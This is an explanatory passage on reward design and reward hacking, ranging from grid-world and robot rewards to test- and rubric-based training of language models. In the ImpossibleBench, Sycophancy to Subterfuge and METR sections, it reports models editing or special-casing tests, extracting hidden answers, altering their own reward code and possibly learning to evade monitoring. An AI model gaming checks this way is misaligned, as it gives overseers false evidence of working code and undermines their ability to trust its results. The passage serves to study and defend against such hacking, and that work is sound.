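| **Drinks for the same time** | **28** | **0.3** | **8.4** |

Even if the creature completes the trip, it earns less than a third as much as it would by drinking. If it becomes thirsty on the way out, it has to turn back without eating. Over a full attempt, a creature that only drinks earns 60 points and scores 0 on the task metric.

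Changing 0.3 to 0, so that the creature is no longer rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty, isn't enough. The trip then earns 9 − 0.35 − 9 = −0.35, while drinking earns 0, so staying at the water is still better. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty makes the reward for the walk back too low. If both hungry states earn the same, as in the plain reward, walking earns as much as drinking and every meal is a gain.

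The same reward may look fine when the food is close. If the food is three steps away, a lucky trip earns 6.55 over 16 steps, while drinking earns 4.8.

### How the experts chose their numbers

Booth and colleagues found from session notes that 83% of the experts had at some point ranked the states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. The expert who wrote the drinking reward reasoned this way, and decided that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the creature visits a state. The researchers think overlooking accumulation was the main cause of the failed rewards. They note that earlier work found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

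The explanation fits the drinking reward well, but ranking states did not always lead to failure. Twenty-five experts ranked states and 14 submitted rewards that encoded the task, so at least nine must have done both. Knowing about accumulation did not always prevent failure either. One expert explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the creature at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. That reward failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

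### When a reward fits only one learner

A reward can encode the task correctly and still work badly with a different learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data.

They define a *learning context* as an algorithm, its settings and the environment. Let $M(r, D)$ be the average task metric when agents train on reward $r$ in the set of contexts $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a few contexts $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ exists with

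$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D),$$

where $D$ is the wider set of contexts in which someone might use the reward.

To measure how common this is, they built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded some that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and ranked the rewards by the task metric summed over all of training. Then they changed a setting and ranked the rewards again. For neural-network algorithms, which took 3 to 11 minutes to train each agent, they used 107 rewards that experts had written during the sessions and that worked in the easier layouts.

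The *rank correlation* between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
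| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

At a correlation of 0.07, a reward that beats another at the first discount factor has only about a 54% chance of also beating it at the second. One of the 107 rewards, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], produced about 232,000 steps without hunger in a million steps of training with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 such steps with A2C.

These correlations may exaggerate the problem for rewards that people would use. If an agent learns almost nothing from many of the 5,196 rewards, chance determines most of their ranking, which pulls the correlation towards zero. A discount factor of 0.5 also changes the task, because food nine steps away is then worth about 0.2% of its full value. These objections apply less to the 107 expert rewards, but with so few, most of their correlations are too uncertain to distinguish from zero or a weak relationship.

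The best of the 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the plain reward rescaled, with a small constant subtracted at every step of a fixed-length attempt, so the creature gets nothing extra for drinking. Among the 107 expert rewards, the plain reward was the best for two of the four algorithms.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting in the one-hour sessions. Twenty-two experts had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. The researchers trained agents on every reward these experts had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 experts (68%), a reward that the expert had abandoned clearly beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm.

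One expert tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], abandoned it, and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, the first gave about 28 steps without hunger per attempt and the second gave 0.2. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first. The two rewards therefore differ mostly in scale, and large numbers can disrupt the training of a neural network.

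The 68% figure also counts experts who picked a worse reward by bad luck, because the test ignores the algorithm each expert chose. The researchers had also asked for a combination of reward, algorithm and settings, so it made sense for experts to fit the reward to the algorithm.

Overfitting is more serious when researchers compare algorithms. A team that tunes the reward on its own algorithm and then uses it to test a rival gives its own algorithm an advantage, perhaps without noticing. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. An engineer who changes the algorithm late in a project can then keep the first definition and retune the second.

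### Whether the deadline caused the errors

Booth and colleagues gave every session a time limit, so their study can't show that the deadline caused the bad rewards. An expert who misunderstands how rewards add up may make the same mistake given a week, though a week would leave more chances to notice a creature that never leaves the water. The study also used only one toy task, and almost all of its experts were students.

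Research on ordinary software offers indirect evidence. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The closest equivalent to specifying a reward is requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a program should do, and only two of the papers dealt with it.

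In one interview study, developers under pressure worked harder but began to omit requirements, code reviews, tests and documentation. In a survey, software designers gave lack of time or budget as their most common reason for not recording why they had made a decision. A reward designer who did the same might leave a weight of 0.3 in the code with no note of what it was meant to achieve.

But a deadline might also have helped in the grid world. Kuutila and colleagues point out that time pressure can stop engineers from *gold plating*, or working on something beyond what the task needs. The experts' shaping was arguably gold plating, and with only ten minutes, more of them might have submitted the plain reward. Experience could matter too, since the review cites a finding that accounting professionals did better under time pressure while accounting students did worse.

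A direct test would randomly assign experts either an hour or a week to write rewards for several tasks, then compare the rewards they submit. This would take a lot of the experts' time, since everyone in the second group would have to give up a week.

### Giving the loop to a language model

If the time per turn is the problem, one answer is to automate the turns. Ma and colleagues did this with Eureka, a system in which a language model, GPT-4, writes the reward code. One search works as follows:

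1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. Eureka trains a policy on each one that runs and scores the policies on the task metric.
4. Eureka keeps the best reward and produces a *reward reflection*, a text that lists the values of each reward term and of the metric at several points during training.
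5. GPT-4 reads the best reward and its reflection, then writes 16 new versions.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds, so one search covers 80 rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. Writing 16 rewards per round protects against faulty code. If half of GPT-4's rewards failed to run, all 16 would fail in only one round out of 65,536. The reflection helps because the metric alone doesn't show which term is causing the problem. For example, a term that stays flat during training may need a larger weight or a different formula. Without the reflection, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

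Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and compared its rewards with the ones the benchmarks' designers wrote. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka did better *or about as well* on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Eureka could train on 80 rewards per search and choose among them using the same metric that decided the result, while the human designers supplied one finished reward per task. But the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which makes Eureka's results more impressive. Eureka may have fitted its rewards to those settings too. Ma and colleagues trained all the final rewards with the same algorithm and settings, so their main comparison can't show whether the rewards are overfit to them.

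When Eureka started from a human reward, it did better than both that reward and Eureka starting from scratch on every task in that test. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at building a reward from them. This fits the one-hour sessions, in which the experts knew that thirst mattered but gave it the wrong numbers.

GPT-4 makes mistakes with numbers too. Ma and colleagues print one of its rewards for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. As printed, the first draft gives *more* reward when the fingertips are far from the object. A revision fixes this, then adds a term called "angular velocity penalty":

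$$-0.2\,e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} \quad \text{when the turning speed } \omega \text{ is above } 0.5.$$

This penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6 to 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so once the object is over the limit, spinning it faster earns more. An engineer who read only the term's name would expect the opposite. The search can keep such a term if the resulting policy scores well on the metric, whether or not anyone understands why.

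Eureka also needs a task metric before it can start. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could write a good metric could arguably write a good reward. The argument is persuasive for driving, but less so for stacking bricks, where success is easy to check and hard to reach by chance. In REvolve, people watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the better clip in each pair. The system turns their choices into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. This removes the need for a metric, but every round has to wait for people to watch the clips.

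### What helps an automated search

By 2026, researchers had published many variations on Eureka, usually with different models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared six methods, using the same language model to write the rewards for all of them. Each search except CARD's trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight.

| Method | What it does with earlier rewards |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the one with the best score |
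| REvolve | Keeps several populations, and revises or combines their members |
| R* | Also moves terms from one reward to another and refits the numbers |
| RF-Agent | Searches a branching tree of earlier rewards |
| CARD | Revises one reward per round and can reject it before training |
| RDA | Revises the one whose policy looks best to a model that views images |

REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. None of the others consistently beat the rest. In this comparison, REvolve ranked rewards by a benchmark score instead of human choices, so human feedback can't explain its lead. The lead may come from keeping more than one reward at a time, which Hazra and colleagues had argued would stop a search from settling too early. CARD did worst, but better than one might expect with about a tenth of the training.

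The researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version.
- Summarising the feedback before the language model reads it.
- Ranking rewards by task success.
- Showing the model the last four turns of its work.

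With 30 tests, chance alone would make about one useless choice look helpful, so one of these four could be a fluke. The other 26 choices had small or unclear effects, but they aren't necessarily useless. They include tips on reward engineering and separate feedback on each reward term. That feedback is a central part of Eureka's reflection, which made a large difference in the original tests. Those tests used different tasks and a different language model, and a stronger model may need less help to find the faulty term.

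Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and arrived at two recipes that combine simple choices. These recipes came first and second across all 21 tasks in the study, and still did when the researchers left out the tasks used to develop them. The researchers also tried checking whether each reward scored an expert's behaviour above random behaviour, but dropped the check because it rejected none of about 600 rewards.

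Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. *A Bird's-Eye View* suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights rather than the structure. Adjusting the weights can help when the sum already includes the right terms, but it can't add a missing one.

As further evidence, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards moved clearly closer in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and clearly further away in ten. But two very different rewards can be equally far from a third, so this doesn't directly show that the model was only changing weights. Some tasks may also have stopped improving because the policies had already nearly solved them.

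In a related experiment, the researchers allowed Eureka 16 rewards per task and varied how many it wrote in each round. On seven of the ten robot-arm tasks, writing all 16 in one round did about as well as writing fewer at a time and revising them. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round did worst. Revision had helped more in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, where two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32 on both sets of tasks. Many of those tasks needed two robot hands and were probably harder. For an engineer with many processors and little time, a single large round is a sensible start, because all the rewards can be tested in parallel in the time of one training run.

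### Faster search and the deadline

In *A Bird's-Eye View*, a search over 40 rewards on HumanoidBench takes about 24 hours of processor time. With eight processors in parallel, that comes to about three hours, plus the time the language model needs to write the code. An engineer could start the search in the morning and have the results that afternoon.

This relieves some of the pressure, because the engineer can repeat promising runs instead of relying on one, and can spend the time on something other than adjusting weights. If the metric is sound, the search also catches errors like the one in the drinking reward. A creature that never eats scores 0, so the search would discard that reward even if its numbers looked sensible.

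When the metric is flawed, a larger search is more likely to exploit it. Suppose one reward in 50 produces a policy that exploits the flaw and outscores every policy that doesn't. Someone who tries four rewards has an 8% chance of finding the exploit. A search through 40 has a 55% chance, and Eureka's five searches, with 400 rewards in total, would almost always find it. These figures assume that each reward is an independent draw. In practice, later rounds revise earlier winners, so a search that finds the exploit is likely to keep it.

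*A Bird's-Eye View* hypothesizes that stronger search methods will widen the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper doesn't test whether the gap grows as methods improve. But HumanoidBench already gives high scores to a robot that hops while facing backward, and a faster search could find that kind of solution sooner.

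Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's automatic reflection with a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and typed corrections. Twenty people who were new to the project then compared videos of this robot with videos of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower and a search that selected on speed alone would have rejected it.

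Finding a flaw sooner helps if someone is watching for it. If a three-hour search produces a hopping robot by mid-afternoon, the engineer can correct the metric and run another search overnight. An engineer whose first search finishes an hour before the deadline has no time for a second one.

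## Writing rewards for language models: tests, rubrics and format checks

Engineers who train a language model to write code or answer questions also have to reduce what they want to one number. They want correct, honest and useful answers. A program can check whether an answer matches a stored one, whether code passes tests, whether the output has the right format, how long it is, or how another model grades it. The program or model that does the checking is called the *verifier*.

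For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds the next piece of text. A rollout is a whole response, including any searches or commands the model runs. The reward usually comes at the end.

The training studies below use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and the verifier scores each one. Each response then gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

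$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of 16 programs passes the tests and earns 3.5 points while the other 15 earn 0.5, the passing program has an advantage of 3.75. If 12 of the 16 pass, each of the 12 has an advantage of only 0.56. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that the same is true of programs that pass by a trick, so training reinforces tricks most strongly on problems where few attempts pass. If all 16 programs score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

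### What simple checks measure

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests, exact matches and F1 scores as examples of *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes without a learned judge.

An exact-match reward gives 1 point if the final answer equals the stored one and 0 otherwise. This suits arithmetic, but it doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. It can also give 0 to "1/2" when the stored answer is "0.5".

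Exact match also favors guessing over answering "I don't know". That answer earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. If the program subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

An F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. It combines the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the stored answer with the share of words in the stored answer that appear in the model's. If the stored answer is "Marie Curie", then "Pierre Curie" scores 0.5 and "not Marie Curie" scores 0.8.

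A format check tests whether the program can read the output. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, code earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The half point is a shaping term, but an empty function also compiles, so it earns as much as a fix that fails only one test.

Length and tool-use penalties discourage padding and needless searches. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, study this reward for a model that searches a collection of documents and cites what it finds:

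$$R = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c - 0.04t - 0.80v - 0.55h - 0.004\ell$$

Here $a$ is answer quality, $g$ is how well the evidence supports the answer, $c$ covers output constraints, $t$ is tool cost, $v$ counts invalid actions and $\ell$ is length. The term $h$ averages seven warning flags, such as citing a passage the model never retrieved.

As with the robots, the weights set how much of one term offsets a given amount of another. One invalid action lowers the reward as much as 20 units of tool use. The length term penalizes a necessary warning as much as an empty sentence, and the tool term penalizes a search that catches an error as much as a wasted one. In paired tests, Liu and colleagues found that deleting the searches behind an answer always raised a simpler reward made only of answer quality and a tool-use penalty.

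Adding more terms to a reward can also hide a failure. Verma describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a sum of several terms, Verma recommends gating the reward on correctness. A strict gate would give every wrong answer 0, so it works only if the model already gets some answers right.

### A bug, two tests and four fixes

Tests are a popular reward for code because they run the program instead of comparing its text with a stored solution. They can still go wrong, as an invented bug shows.

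A restaurant app has a function that splits a bill equally, in whole cents. A user reports that splitting \$10.00 among three people gives \$3.33 each, which adds up to \$9.99. The model's task is to make the shares add up to the bill while keeping them as equal as possible.

An engineer writes two tests. The first checks that 1,000 cents split three ways gives 334, 333 and 333, in that order. The second checks that 900 cents still gives 300 each, to catch a fix that breaks what already worked.

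| Fix | 1,000 cents, three people | 1,100 cents, three people | Tests | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives spare cents to the first people | 334, 333, 333 | 367, 367, 366 | Pass | Yes |
| Gives spare cents to the last people | 333, 333, 334 | 366, 367, 367 | Fail | Yes |
| Gives the first person one cent if any are left over | 334, 333, 333 | 367, 366, 366 | Pass | No, a cent is missing |
| Returns the expected list for 1,000 and three, otherwise changes nothing | 334, 333, 333 | 366, 366, 366 | Pass | No, two cents are missing |

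The tests reject a correct fix because it gives the spare cent to a different person, although the request didn't specify who should get it. They accept two wrong fixes because neither test leaves more than one spare cent. The tests are a misspecified reward because both wrong fixes score above a correct one.

A better test would try many bills and group sizes, then check that the shares add up to the bill and differ by at most one cent. It would accept both correct fixes and reject both wrong ones. It takes more thought to write because the engineer has to define a correct split instead of recording one example. The test still doesn't check whether the code is readable or whether the model broke another part of the app.

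### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI has measured how often tests misjudge code in two *benchmarks*, sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. *SWE-bench Verified* has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a human fixed it. The model's change counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

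One task was to make the program pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests run. Another task came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three even though its description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. Choosing problems this way also makes the audit better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work, since a model would tend to pass tests that accept wrong work.

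OpenAI first recommended *SWE-bench Pro* as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

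This audit also found tests that would let an incomplete fix pass. That was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review applied it to 4.1%. The gap suggests that these tests are hard to recognise, even for people looking for them.

Both estimates come from OpenAI, whose models these benchmarks rank. It benefits if low scores turn out to be the tests' fault, although the second audit also meant retracting its own advice. The audits covered benchmarks rather than training rewards, so a company's private training tests may be better or worse. But training tasks built from old code changes in the same way probably have similar faults. OpenAI notes that people wrote such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out.

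The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could come from incomplete fixes, and others from memory or copying. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, and in one case its written reasoning recalled release notes that mentioned a required but unstated parameter. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

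In GRPO training, a test that no legitimate fix can pass may do little harm at first, because every attempt in the group fails it and none gains an advantage over the others. It becomes harmful when an attempt passes some other way, because training then reinforces that attempt.

### When passing means cheating

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models find such a way. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. In the *one-off* version, they changed one expected result, so a test might require 5 where the correct answer is 4. In the *conflicting* version, they added a second test that required a different result from the first.

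A language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original human fix or the unchanged code could pass. They told the models to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone and, in the main experiments, to stop if the tests were flawed. Any pass therefore counted as cheating. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed.

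They tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7) and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, it cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected result, like the fourth fix for the restaurant bill, or code that gave different results on successive calls. When one test required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string.

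Cheating rates depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks, so it seems harsh to call every pass under that prompt cheating. But both models also cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that didn't ask them to pass the tests.

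Three other changes have direct uses in reward design:

- Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, though models also solved fewer of the original tasks.
- Making the tests read-only prevented edits without that loss, but models could still write code to fit a particular test.
- Letting a model stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

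The last result suggests that a reward should give some credit for a useful refusal, such as reporting that a test is broken. If reporting the problem scores 0 and tricking the test scores 1, training favours tricking the test.

Asking another model to catch the cheating was less reliable. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, a model kept behaviour it was supposed to change and justified this as "backward compatibility".

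These rates come from rigged tasks, so they don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work. They also describe finished models from 2025 and don't show whether training on tests taught those models to cheat.

Li and colleagues observed this kind of cheating during training. They started from two runs in which about a quarter of all attempts passed the tests without solving the task. In one, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. But the model also wrote the target into its solution file, so it could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7. In the other, the model defined its own function for running the tests, and the grader used that function. Both models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and the researchers had chosen set-ups known for this problem. They measured the cheating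 by running a stronger verifier on every attempt, and tested whether spot checks by that verifier could suppress it.

### Rubrics graded by another model

Medical advice and explanations of research usually have no test to pass. Engineers often reward them with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, which a second language model marks as met or not met. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge's mark $s_k$ is 1 or 0, the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

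$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric makes the designer's priorities visible, since anyone can read the list and object to a criterion. But the judge can mark a criterion wrongly, and the rubric can leave out something that matters.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Noise mostly averages out over many answers, but a model can keep exploiting a bias, such as the higher scores some reward models gave to long answers.

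In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models not used in training then graded the same answers on the same rubrics.

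Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three outside models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

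Eventually, most of the weak judge's new credits were false. The most common error, about a third of 53,447 cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Splitting such criteria seems an easy improvement, though the study didn't test it.

A stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. When the three outside models followed the rubric, they chose the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

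Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a likely reason. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge checking that a claim was true. If a criterion only requires an answer to give a maximum dose, an answer with the wrong dose can meet it. It is also much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way an answer could mislead someone.

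The study acknowledges its limits. All the judges were language models, which may share blind spots, and each configuration had only one training run. The link between the rubrics' content and the worse answers is a correlation. The judges might just dislike long answers, but that wouldn't explain why the number of incorrect claims also rose.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout* when they graded answers to unfamiliar medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger one. The average score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the average from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a model can meet them by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary.

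Yang and colleagues tried removing a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single trick would always be rewarded. On science questions, the stronger judge's score later fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. But removing criteria can't fix a rubric that lacks a criterion it needs. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training, which seems better suited to that problem.

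### Why the damage can spread

A model that learns to edit a test may do something similar wherever its work faces an automatic check, so a few faulty tests may lead to more than a few bad bug fixes. Zhong and colleagues describe *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Denison and others, in which models trained in simple environments with exploitable rewards went on to exploit more complex ones. Some altered their own reward function and training code and avoided detection. A November 2025 paper from Anthropic studies misalignment that emerges from reward hacking in production training.

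Cheating also distorts the measurements people use to decide whether a model is safe to release. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

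METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
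|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these is a neutral choice. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work, and discarding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

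METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this made the behaviour easier to detect. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade monitoring. A reward term that penalises cheating can create this problem, because it penalises only the cheating that a verifier catches. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

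## Checking a reward function before training

A reward function is a program, so an engineer can run it on examples before training. The simplest checks can be done by hand. Other checks need a simulator, a few hours of programming or people to rank rollouts, but they can find faults the designer didn't think to look for.

### Scoring a few rollouts by hand

The designer imagines five or six rollouts, ranks them from best to worst, and then adds up the reward for each. The ranking has to come first because it's easy for the designer to find reasons to agree with a number they've already seen. A useful set includes the intended behaviour, doing nothing, a real attempt that narrowly fails, a failure that makes plenty of progress first, and the easiest way anyone can think of to get reward without doing the task.

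Knox considers a mismatch between the two orders the most powerful sign of a misaligned reward. The slides include a 2020 driving reward by Wang and colleagues, and a few lines of arithmetic show that it fails this check. The car gets 100 points for reaching its goal and −50 for either colliding or running out of time. At every earlier step, it loses points if it drives below a target speed. A car that stays parked until time runs out therefore gets the same −50 as one that crashes, and it loses more points along the way.

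With a simulator, the designer can script behaviours instead of imagining them. *A Bird's-Eye View*, for example, tested HumanoidBench with a scripted backward hop. The bad behaviours have to be plausible, because a check that compares expert behaviour with random behaviour is too easy to pass. The same study tried that check and dropped it.

Hand scoring catches reversals and ties among the rollouts on the list. It misses tricks that nobody thought to include, so it helps to ask a colleague to suggest a few more.

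### Eight sanity checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into eight checks and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They found 19 papers and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they had enough information to calculate the returns of simple drives.

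| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for how to behave, with no argument that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Wrong order | A rollout scores above one that everybody would prefer | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong level of risk | A gamble that people would refuse scores above the safe choice | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager's estimated rate |
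| 4. Loopholes | A policy keeps doing something unwanted that raises its return | No blatant cases |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no term | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until a policy looked right | All 8 whose designers described the process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The reward, discount factor, stopping rule or step length is missing | 9 of 10 |

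A reward function that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while the other checks only flag possible problems that need a closer look.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed no discounting. Presumably everyone involved would choose the parked car, but only two of the nine rewards scored it higher.

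The shaping terms are a likely source of such errors, because they reward habits that usually go with good driving. One paper penalised lane changes, so its car would lose points for moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether they changed the best policy. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping two functions, one for the outcomes that matter and one for the shaping terms, so that the designer can compute the return without shaping.

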